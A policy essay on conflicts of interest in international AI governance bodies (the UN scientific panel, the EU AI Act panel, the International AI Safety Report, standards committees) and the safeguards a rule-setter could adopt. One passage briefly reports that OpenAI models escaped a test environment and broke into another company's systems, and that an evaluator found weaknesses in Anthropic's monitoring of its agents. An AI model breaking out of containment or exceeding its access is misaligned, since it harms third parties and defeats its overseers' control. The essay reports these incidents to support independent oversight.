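More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in the autumn of 2025, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel. The UN agencies ITU and UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

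The Inquirer quoted an American delegate complaining about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel. The complaint is partly fair, because the published criteria, such as expertise and gender balance, do not show why one qualified applicant was chosen over another. But the United States also objected to the panel's existence, so it would probably not have voted for the panel even if the selection had been more open.

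Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, panel members are unpaid, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rules exclude UN employees but not company employees, so one AI developer could in principle have two of its staff on the panel.

Oweke counts four panel members whose main jobs are at big American technology firms. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. Three more members help run other companies: Andrei Neznamov at the Russian bank Sberbank, Román Orús at Multiverse Computing and Awa Bousso Dramé at CoastGIS. Some of the professors on the panel have co-founded firms. Ukraine abstained in the vote and raised a possible conflict of interest involving the expert Russia had nominated.

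Seven out of 40 members is a small minority, and people who work inside AI companies know things that most professors don't. However, the panel seeks broad agreement, which gives each member more influence over the wording than a vote would. Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the panel with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, told the General Assembly that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. A member who objected to an awkward finding might therefore get it softened. Bengio said that nobody had a veto and that members could have recorded a dissent at the end of the report, but none did.

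### How the panel handles conflicts

Ressa and Bengio spoke at a briefing on 19 June 2026, shortly before the panel published its first report. The EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members had ties to technology companies, AI labs or national research institutes. Ressa listed ongoing disclosures, confidentiality arrangements, limited roles for support staff and strict limits on who could attend meetings or see documents, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). She added that members talked openly with one another about any concern over undue influence.

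Apart from the disclosures, these measures mainly keep outsiders away and do little about a member who already has a seat. Ressa's list did not include recusal. Bengio said every member could read the drafts of all seven working groups and attend their meetings. This helps members catch each other's mistakes, but it also lets a company's employee comment on a passage about the employer's own models.

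According to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), released on 1 July, panel members also have the legal status of UN experts on mission, and each has promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. A member employed by an AI company can keep that promise and still have a salary and shares that depend on the company's success.

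### Who pays for the panel

The resolution encourages governments, foundations and the private sector to support the panel through voluntary contributions, and calls for those contributions to be made public. WHO bars companies from paying for comparable work on its health guidelines.

The report lists its donors as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund created by the founder of eBay. It names no company, and it states that the panel could not have done its work without these donors. It gives no amounts, so readers can't tell whether the fund paid for one meeting or most of the budget. It is debatable whether a list of names fulfils the resolution's call for contributions to be public, since a contribution normally includes an amount.

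The panel is better protected from influence by the UN's own staff. According to Oweke, governments did not want the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat, because UN bodies compete for mandates and money. The office still coordinates it, but the three people who helped with editing and drafting, all from United Nations University, answered to the panel on content and to the university only on administration. The UN does not review or approve the findings.

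Elsewhere, the UN works much more closely with AI companies. In July 2026 Common Dreams reported that the UN and ITU were convening a separate AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, and Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame. Amazon's chief executive is also a member. The ITU was one of the agencies that reviewed candidates for the panel that assesses AI, and Salesforce's chief scientist sits on that panel.

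### The July critique and what followed

A week after the report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not established the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, objected that the UN had named donors without disclosing amounts or conditions, and had published no declarations of individual members' interests. They asked for this information and for recusal rules. They also stressed that its absence was not evidence of capture, or industry control of the panel.

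The critics' objection to the panel's evidence goes further, because publishing members' shareholdings would not resolve it. The panel warned that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, yet it relied heavily on figures from developers or people close to them. The critics' example is less convincing, though. They object to estimates of how fast the length of tasks AI agents can complete is doubling, but the best-known estimates come from METR, a nonprofit evaluator that sells no models.

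Tucker and colleagues also noticed that the report gives more space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to everyday harms, which matches the research interests of some prominent panel members. This emphasis may be right, but readers cannot judge that without an account of how the panel chose its priorities.

The critics have ties of their own. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and the Omidyar Network has funded Tech Policy Press, which published the article. Short notes below the article disclose both facts, which suggests that such disclosure need not be a great burden.

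The dispute returned in September. Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts. A tie to a company's funder is usually a weaker interest than a job at the company, but it could still matter if the funder stands to profit from the company's growth.

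The most specific description of the panel's safeguards comes from a newsletter. In November, Kahl (2026) wrote in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN had assessed candidates' declarations before nomination and agreed on measures where necessary, including recusal. Kahl presents this as an example of good practice. If he is right, the UN does manage members' conflicts, but the critics' complaint still stands because outsiders cannot see how. The UN's list of members contains short biographies but no declarations, and the panel does not appear to have published a recusal procedure. Outsiders also cannot check whether any member has had to withdraw, or from which subject.

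### The EU's scientific panel

The EU has a scientific panel with a different job, helping to enforce its AI Act. According to a call for applicants from the European Commission (2025), the experts advise the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, on matters such as which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". Developers of those models have extra legal duties, including testing them and reporting serious incidents, so although the panel only advises, its opinion on a single model could cost or save the developer a lot of money.

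The independence rule is correspondingly strict. The European Commission (2025) states in its regulation setting up the panel that experts should be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. Under the call for applicants, members cannot have a job or a contract with a provider. The employees of Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft who sit on the UN panel could therefore not serve on this one.

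Experts must also declare any interest that could compromise their independence or could reasonably seem to, including relevant circumstances of close family members. The European Commission requires them to submit the declaration with their application and update it before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The declarations should be public. The AI Act requires the AI Office to set up procedures to manage and prevent conflicts, so this is not left to the experts themselves. Experts are paid for tasks the office gives them, which makes strict conditions easier to justify than for the UN's volunteers.

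Under the Act, "provider" covers anyone who develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into use under their own name. Read literally, the rule could exclude a professor whose small start-up sells software for reading X-rays, even if the panel's work concerns only the largest language models. However, an investor in an AI company is not a provider, so a scientist whose laboratory depends on that investor's donations would probably have to declare the tie but would not automatically be excluded.

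The EU loses some expertise this way, since few people outside the leading companies have trained a frontier model. It can partly make up for this because the Act, much like the tobacco guidelines, lets the Commission demand documents and information from the companies.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, much like the UN panel, summarises research for governments without recommending particular policies. It grew out of the AI summit that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in 2023. Bengio chaired the report, and he and more than 100 other experts had full discretion over the 2026 edition, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026).

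Governments contribute to the *International AI Safety Report* through an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the nominees' role as technical feedback only. They are also supposed to promote the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. A nominee can come from industry. The advisers on the first edition included Sony's chief technology officer, according to *30 countries to contribute to international scientific report on advanced AI safety*. His role as an adviser would have carried less risk than a seat among the writers, because the writers could decline to follow his advice.

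One official check for conflicts is on record, but its contents are not public. In April 2025 the British government announced that it would give a £720,000 contract, without competition, to Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded. The report needed staff who answered to its chair, and Mila could employ them. Procurement law required officials to assess conflicts of interest. Kahl reports that a minister was asked in the House of Lords to publish the assessment or a summary, and replied that the law required only confirmation that officials had carried it out.

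The two scientific assessments also overlap. Ressa told the General Assembly that the UN panel had relied on the AI Safety Report as an important source, so Bengio was co-chairing a panel that had to judge his own earlier work. He gains no money from this, and 39 other members could challenge him. But governments should not treat agreement between the two reports as independent confirmation.

### The government testing institutes

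Several governments have institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. In November 2024, ten members, including the EU, launched an international network to coordinate this work. Its founding mission statement covers research, testing, guidance and inclusion, but has no section on conflicts of interest. The network does not license models, and its members remain under their own governments' rules, so a conflict of interest could arise in one institute without the others having a formal way to deal with it.

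The most likely conflict of interest is institutional. Testers often need a company's cooperation to examine a model before release, so their institute has a reason not to anger the company. Some funding also comes from industry. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds safety research, had raised £27 million from government, industry and philanthropic partners by February 2026.

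Kahl uses that project to show how hard it is to check individual interests. Bengio joined its expert advisory board in July 2025. The project later awarded up to £697,756 to LawZero, the nonprofit he founded, for research he leads. In October 2026 the government told the House of Lords that the board had no role in choosing grants, which removes the most obvious problem. The government was also asked what interests board members had declared and whether any had recused themselves, but it did not answer. Advisers can also influence a programme's priorities before anyone applies for money. The institute published its first call for proposals on the day it announced the board, and it is not known whether it had consulted the members beforehand.

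### Company members in European standard-setting

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, comes closest to setting rules. It writes technical standards to support the AI Act. Once the Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Using the standards is voluntary, but this presumption gives companies a strong incentive to use them.

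Companies normally take part in JTC 21. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, and those experts often work for firms that will have to apply the resulting standards. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members and found that 55% came from companies or consultancies. That share is far higher than on the UN panel, although JTC 21's texts have much more direct legal effect.

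The usual defence of developers' involvement is the one ICAO makes for engine makers, that a standard for testing software is useless if developers can't apply it. Standard-setters also rely on a balance of interests rather than impartial members. National bodies vote on the texts, and EU-funded groups representing consumers and workers may take part, but a small consumer group cannot attend as many drafting meetings as a large company. The Commission's decision on whether to cite a standard is a stronger check, provided its officials can spot a weak test method in a long technical document.

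### Absent or merely undocumented

Some safeguards were deliberately left out. The UN panel does not ban company employees, its resolution invites funding from companies, and JTC 21 does not require its experts to be independent of industry. The resolution also does not require publication of members' declarations. The UN could publish them anyway, but members might object if they had expected confidentiality.

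Other safeguards may exist but be unpublished. The UN panel reportedly has recusal arrangements, and UN staff must know how much each donor gave. The British government holds the conflict-of-interest assessment for the Mila contract, and the Alignment Project's advisers may have declared their interests. Officials could resolve these doubts by publishing what they have, with personal details removed.

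The missing rules would be harder to add. Governments will have a chance to reconsider the UN panel's terms of reference when the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, the agreement behind the panel, at the session that begins in September 2027. The panel could publish its own procedures sooner, for instance with its annual report, which is planned for May 2027 according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report* page.

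## Which safeguards an AI safety rule-setter could adopt

Fuller disclosure may be enough for a panel that only summarises research. A body that decided which AI models developers must test before release would need stricter rules, because a single threshold in its text could delay a company's main product. How strict they should be depends partly on what kind of industry AI is, and AI developers have something in common with three industries that intergovernmental bodies treat differently. WHO excludes tobacco companies and lets drug makers comment on guidelines but not fund them, while ICAO lets aircraft makers join its working groups.

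### Tobacco firms, drug makers or aircraft makers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known comparison between technology companies and the tobacco industry. Cigarette makers funded universities to look responsible, influence their decisions, steer research and find sympathetic academics to promote. Abdalla and Abdalla looked for the same pattern among 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. They cite leaked documents in which Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", and they checked the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities.

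Of the 149 professors whose funding could be established, 52% had received money directly from one of the companies. The share with any tie, including past jobs and student funding, was 84%. Many other professors had published too little to classify, so the safer claim is that at least 29% of all 267 had direct funding and at least 47% had some tie. Some of those ties were old, such as an internship or a doctoral grant.

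Abdalla and Abdalla call their analogy between technology and tobacco companies imperfect, because most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and because it is harder to trace harm to an algorithm than a death to smoking. They also do not claim that technology companies meant to distort research, because no lawsuit had released files like the tobacco companies'.

*Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, June 2026) lists 27 ways in which AI companies can gain control over regulation and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The articles covered large AI events, so the count reflects what journalists chose to report about those events. Birhane and colleagues do not claim to measure how much capture has occurred. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the companies' techniques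 to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries.

AI developers lobby and fund research, as tobacco companies do, but this is a weak reason to exclude them because most large industries do the same. Drug makers do, and WHO still works with them. Governments excluded tobacco companies because their interests were irreconcilable with public health and they had a record of deception. But an AI developer can still sell a model that has passed a safety test, much as a drug maker can sell a medicine that has passed its trials.

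A developer's position is close to a cigarette maker's when a rule would cap models' capabilities or pause their development, because the policy succeeds only if the company gives up the product it plans to sell. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that AI companies choose leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that these leaders expect large personal rewards from building it. They will therefore probably lobby against such rules. A rule-setter could reasonably ask developers how to measure a model's capabilities but exclude them from deciding whether to limit those capabilities.

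The case against wider exclusion is that regulators need developers' knowledge. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed policy experts in early 2024, none of them known to work for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence companies had. This is only mildly reassuring now, because the interviews took place before the United States had any such rules in force. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence. Excluding companies from meetings would do little to prevent this, because a company can promote its own safety policy as the model for regulation without attending.

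Drug makers are the closest match for rules on testing. The company makes the product, runs many of the tests and holds the results, so the regulator has to demand the data and decide for itself. Aviation is a weaker match because many victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack, unlike airline passengers, might never have been the industry's customers. Aviation regulators also have well-established tests. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that methods for evaluating AI are still maturing, which makes a company's technical claims harder to check.

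### What developers control

Developers decide who may examine their strongest models. In December 2025 most outside evaluators had no more access than ordinary users, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two later cases in which evaluators worked inside a company. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks testing how Anthropic monitors its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

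The investigators at OpenAI could not query the model involved. OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the investigators' report, apart from an agreed description of the work. The chief executives of both companies have since promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, but these promises are voluntary.

*Frontier AI Auditing* warns that many of the best specialists hold shares in AI developers and that excluding them all could leave too few qualified people. Some could not sell their shares at short notice because many of the companies are private. Others may want a job in the industry later. One expert told Wei and colleagues that few credible people in AI policy were both independent of industry and unlikely to join it after working in government. Kalkar and colleagues add that evaluators and developers' staff often share friends and ideas about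 which risks matter, which a declaration form would not reveal.

The industry's money also reaches people who work outside it. Academics often depend on companies for the computing power to study large models, and *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls the norms for disclosing industry funding lenient. Foundations pay for some independent work instead. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recommends them as the main funders of a proposed AI monitoring body because they can be independent of developers, but acknowledges that AI safety donors are concentrated in the United States and have their own assumptions about risk. Some donors have also invested in developers, as the dispute over the UN panel showed. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the field's nonprofit income comes from these donors.

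### Declarations, recusal and waiting periods

A public register of interests would be one of the cheapest safeguards. It should cover shares and options in any AI developer or major supplier, including shares that an employer has promised but not yet handed over. A researcher who left a developer last year may have most of their wealth in such holdings. A minimum value for declarations, such as WHO's $5,000, would work badly because private companies have no daily share price and their value can rise several-fold within a year. It would be simpler to make people declare every direct holding but not their holdings in broad investment funds, since almost anyone with a pension may indirectly own part of a developer.

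The register would expose hidden stakes, but it would also reduce candidates' privacy, and a few would probably refuse to serve. Publishing values in broad bands would protect some of that privacy. The secretariat would also need a way to check the entries, because outsiders usually cannot look up who owns a private company. It could ask candidates for permission to confirm their holdings with former employers.

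The experiments with advisers suggest that disclosure alone may change little, so people with large stakes should also stay out of decisions. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a rule that nobody should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. That rule is sensible for a decision about one model but too narrow for a general threshold, because a shareholder in one developer gains if the threshold exempts that company's models and covers a rival's. The people who draft or approve a threshold should therefore own no direct stake in any developer.

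That would exclude some excellent people. For company audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a compromise in which the lead auditor may hold no direct shares in the audited company, but other team members may if they disclose them. A rule-setter could similarly let shareholders help with technical tests but not with the text of the rules. Someone who cannot yet sell their shares could still appear as a witness, as at the European Medicines Agency.

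A waiting period, or cooling-off period, delays staff from joining an AI developer after they leave the rule-setting body. Charnock and colleagues point out that it reduces the temptation to favour a future employer, and that American nuclear inspectors, bank supervisors and auditors already face such rules. It also makes recruitment harder. An international body would struggle to enforce the rule because it cannot discipline someone who has left. It could instead keep paying former staff during the waiting period and stop if they joined a developer. This would be expensive, but fair to people giving up a large salary.

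*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests giving people from developers narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. Charnock and colleagues consider it impractical and undesirable to exclude everyone who has ever had ties to a developer. A three-year ban, which the EMA applies to some former drug company staff, would probably deprive an AI body of too many people who understand current systems. One year seems a reasonable starting point, though the right length is largely a guess.

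### Money, loaned staff and nonprofits

Banning developers from funding rule-writing would keep the body from depending on them. The ban should cover free computing and other gifts in kind. But testing advanced models is expensive, so the body would need other funding.

Companies could still pay if the law set the amount and they had no say in how the body spent it. Kalkar and colleagues give two American examples. Listed companies and brokers must fund the board that oversees auditors, and drug makers have paid fees since 1992 towards the government's review of their medicines. A company that dislikes a decision cannot cut these payments in response. An international body has no power to tax companies, so governments would have to collect the money and pass it on.

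Voluntary funds are a weaker safeguard. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on users' posts, but the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund for independent testing, with initial money from members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. Pooling the money would stop any one company from rewarding an evaluator it favours. But if payments were voluntary, the companies could all stop paying when they disliked the results.

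A ban on loaned staff would hurt an AI body more than it hurts WHO, because developers employ many of the few people who have trained the strongest models. Companies already help fund technical posts in government. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that extra technical expertise in congressional offices sometimes made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. The experts may have prevented bad rules or weakened good ones, and outsiders could not tell which. The body should therefore hire its own specialists for drafting, even if this takes longer.

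Nonprofits need a different check from the one WHO applies to company-funded charities. Martens and Seitz (2019), in *Rules of engagement between the UN and private actors*, point out that foundations often got their money from companies or hold shares in them. An AI safety group could refuse every gift from developers and still depend on a donor whose fortune is mostly in one developer's shares. An arm's-length test should therefore cover what a group's largest donors own, as well as who they are.

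The tobacco treaty's rule against accepting any industry money would be too strict, because it could disqualify much of the academic field if applied to universities. The body could instead treat a group as part of the industry if more than, say, a fifth of its income came from developers or their major shareholders. Such a group could still send comments but could not help draft safety rules. The percentage would be arbitrary, but it would give officials a consistent starting point, which FENSA does not. It would also mean more paperwork for small groups and less privacy for donors.

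### Delegates, comments and drafting

Government delegates should declare their employer, any recent work for a developer and any shares in one. If the body published these declarations, they would reveal any company employee serving as a country's delegate, but not whether a government had adopted its national developer's position. Two of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who helped found the developer Mistral and then lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. He could have persuaded a French negotiator who had none of these interests to declare.

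Publishing the comments that companies submit would let rivals and academics check them. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied 2,664 substantial comments on 40 proposed American rules and requests for information about AI. In comments of equal length, businesses cited less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This is some evidence against the fear that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material in their comments. However, the researchers counted citations, so they could have missed measurements that companies supplied without a source.

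The study could not capture what companies told officials in private. Tran and colleagues also cite research showing that in about two-thirds of the cases where American agencies referred to public comments, they did not change the binding text. Publishing comments is still worthwhile because outsiders can compare them with the final rule. The main drawback is the time needed to read them, since the researchers began with 13,698 comments, most of them short. Companies could put trade secrets in a confidential annex if they published a summary of its contents.

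The most valuable safeguard is probably to separate giving evidence from drafting, as the tobacco guidelines and EMA's witness role do. Developers would demonstrate their systems, hand over test results and answer questions, then leave before anyone discussed the wording. A rule drafted without them could prove unworkable, but the body could reduce that risk by holding a second hearing on the finished draft.

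Separation requires staff who can question what companies tell them. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that policymakers who know too little turn to the dominant technology companies, which have a stake in the outcome. Separation also requires a way to handle companies that withhold evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that industries facing regulation have often delayed it by casting doubt on the evidence, which is easier for a company that controls the data. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason. A rule-setter could similarly presume that a model is dangerous enough to need testing until its developer provides data showing otherwise.

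### A hypothetical case: three offers and a testing threshold

Suppose states are negotiating a rule under which a developer must let outsiders test a model before release if the model scores above a certain level on a hacking test. The secretariat is running the hacking test on existing models to help states choose the level. A large developer offers the secretariat $3 million worth of free computing, an experienced evaluator for a year at the company's expense, and a draft of the rule.

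Under the ban on developers' money, the secretariat must refuse the free computing. If it accepted, the developer might see which tests the secretariat was running, or might withdraw the computing before the secretariat could repeat a disputed test. The secretariat should still ask for free access to the developer's own model, because that access provides evidence, and should ask every other developer for the same.

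The secretariat must then find computing power elsewhere. It could use a member state's public supercomputer or pay a cloud company the market price. Several of the largest cloud companies also develop AI, so the secretariat should use more than one supplier and keep its test questions on machines it controls. It would need funding for more than one year. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of AI evaluation in Africa, argues that independent evaluation needs dedicated computing, a permanent team and a mandate lasting several years. It found no African institution with all three. Kenya's AI safety institute has the team and the mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing.

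The ban on secondments also requires the secretariat to decline the loaned evaluator. It could not hire her to draft the rule next month either, because the waiting period would apply and she probably owns shares in her employer. She could appear as a witness, explain where the trial tends to give misleading scores, and answer written questions that the secretariat would publish with her replies.

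For its permanent team, the secretariat could recruit from universities and smaller evaluation groups, or borrow staff from the government institutes that test AI. The institutes' network has members in Japan, Kenya and Singapore, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Borrowed staff might favour their own country's developers and may have worked for one, so they should declare their interests too.

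The secretariat can accept a company's draft text, but only as a published comment under the company's name. It should not use the draft as the starting point for negotiations, because delegates would then have to justify every change to it. Kalkar and colleagues report a recent parallel in the United States, where a draft bill from Anthropic suggested government action only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an AI-enabled attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That might be a defensible trigger for stopping a release, but it would be a poor trigger for testing, because someone would have to test the model first to find the danger.

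The secretariat could check the company's proposed level by publishing a list of which existing models fall above and below it, and doing the same for several alternative levels. Delegates would then see if the company's own model fell just below its proposed level while two rivals' models fell just above. The company might still be right that the level marks a real jump in danger, but it would have to show why.

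The company could then give its draft to a friendly government to propose as its own. The secretariat could not refuse a proposal from a state, and delegates' declarations might not reveal the company's role if none of its employees sat on the delegation. But the states could require each government to say whether an outside organisation had written any part of its proposal. The published comment would also make copied passages easy to find.

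### What needs states' consent

A secretariat could introduce many of these safeguards through its staff contracts, its invitations to experts and its working methods. It could not impose them on governments, as the tobacco treaty's secretariat found when it sought the power to exclude delegates with conflicts of interest.

| Safeguard | What a secretariat could do alone | What states would have to agree |
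|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Require and publish them for staff and appointed experts | Require and publish them for delegates |
| Recusal and waiting periods | Write them into contracts and experts' terms | Apply them to governments' own negotiators |
| Developers' money and staff | Decline both | Replace them through membership fees or a levy |
| Nonprofits' funding | Check it before inviting a group to a consultation | Make it a ground for refusing observer status |
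| Comments | Publish companies' submissions | Make governments name the outside authors of their proposals |
| Evidence and drafting | Keep companies out of the secretariat's drafting | Keep them out of negotiating groups and make developers share evidence |

The division would depend on the body's founding treaty, and if the secretariat went too far on its own, member states could reverse its rules or cut its budget. The secretariat should therefore start with measures that governments have little reason to resist and that require little money, such as publishing companies' comments and keeping companies out of the first draft. States could more easily agree to the stricter rules when they create the body, before anyone holds a seat or a job that the rules would threaten.

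Access to the models would be the hardest point to settle, because only governments can compel a company to provide it. In July 2026 Illinois passed a law requiring large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, by auditors who do not depend on them financially. A treaty could oblige each member state to pass a similar law and share the audit results with the rule-setter. If the few states where the leading developers are based refused, the rule-setter might have no way to test the most important models, even if it took no money from industry.
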